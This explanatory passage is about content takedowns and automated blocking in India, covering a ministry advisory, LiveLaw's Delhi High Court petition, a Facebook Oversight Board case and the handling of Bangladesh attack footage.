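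Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2 December 2026) reports that the technology ministry has advised platforms to share takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the affected users. The advice doesn't cover orders under Section 69A, so some users could still not be told what they allegedly did wrong.

Automated blocking makes mistakes harder to notice. In November 2026, the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) reported on its own petition challenging compulsory automated blocking under the IT rules in the Delhi High Court. LiveLaw wants the court to restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings that viewers in India can no longer see. The court has issued notice, which only requires the other side to respond.

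Companies can make the same mistake under their own rules. In November 2020 a Facebook user shared a Punjabi-language television interview about the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS. Facebook removed the post under its rule on dangerous organisations, didn't review the user's appeal, and restored it only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board urged the company to avoid mistakes that silence religious minorities.

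The videos from Bangladesh of attackers walking past police could easily provoke revenge, but they are also some of the best evidence that the police stood by. A platform could hide such footage from users near the town for a few days and keep a copy for courts and reporters. If matching software deleted every copy worldwide, the victims might be left with only the police's account.
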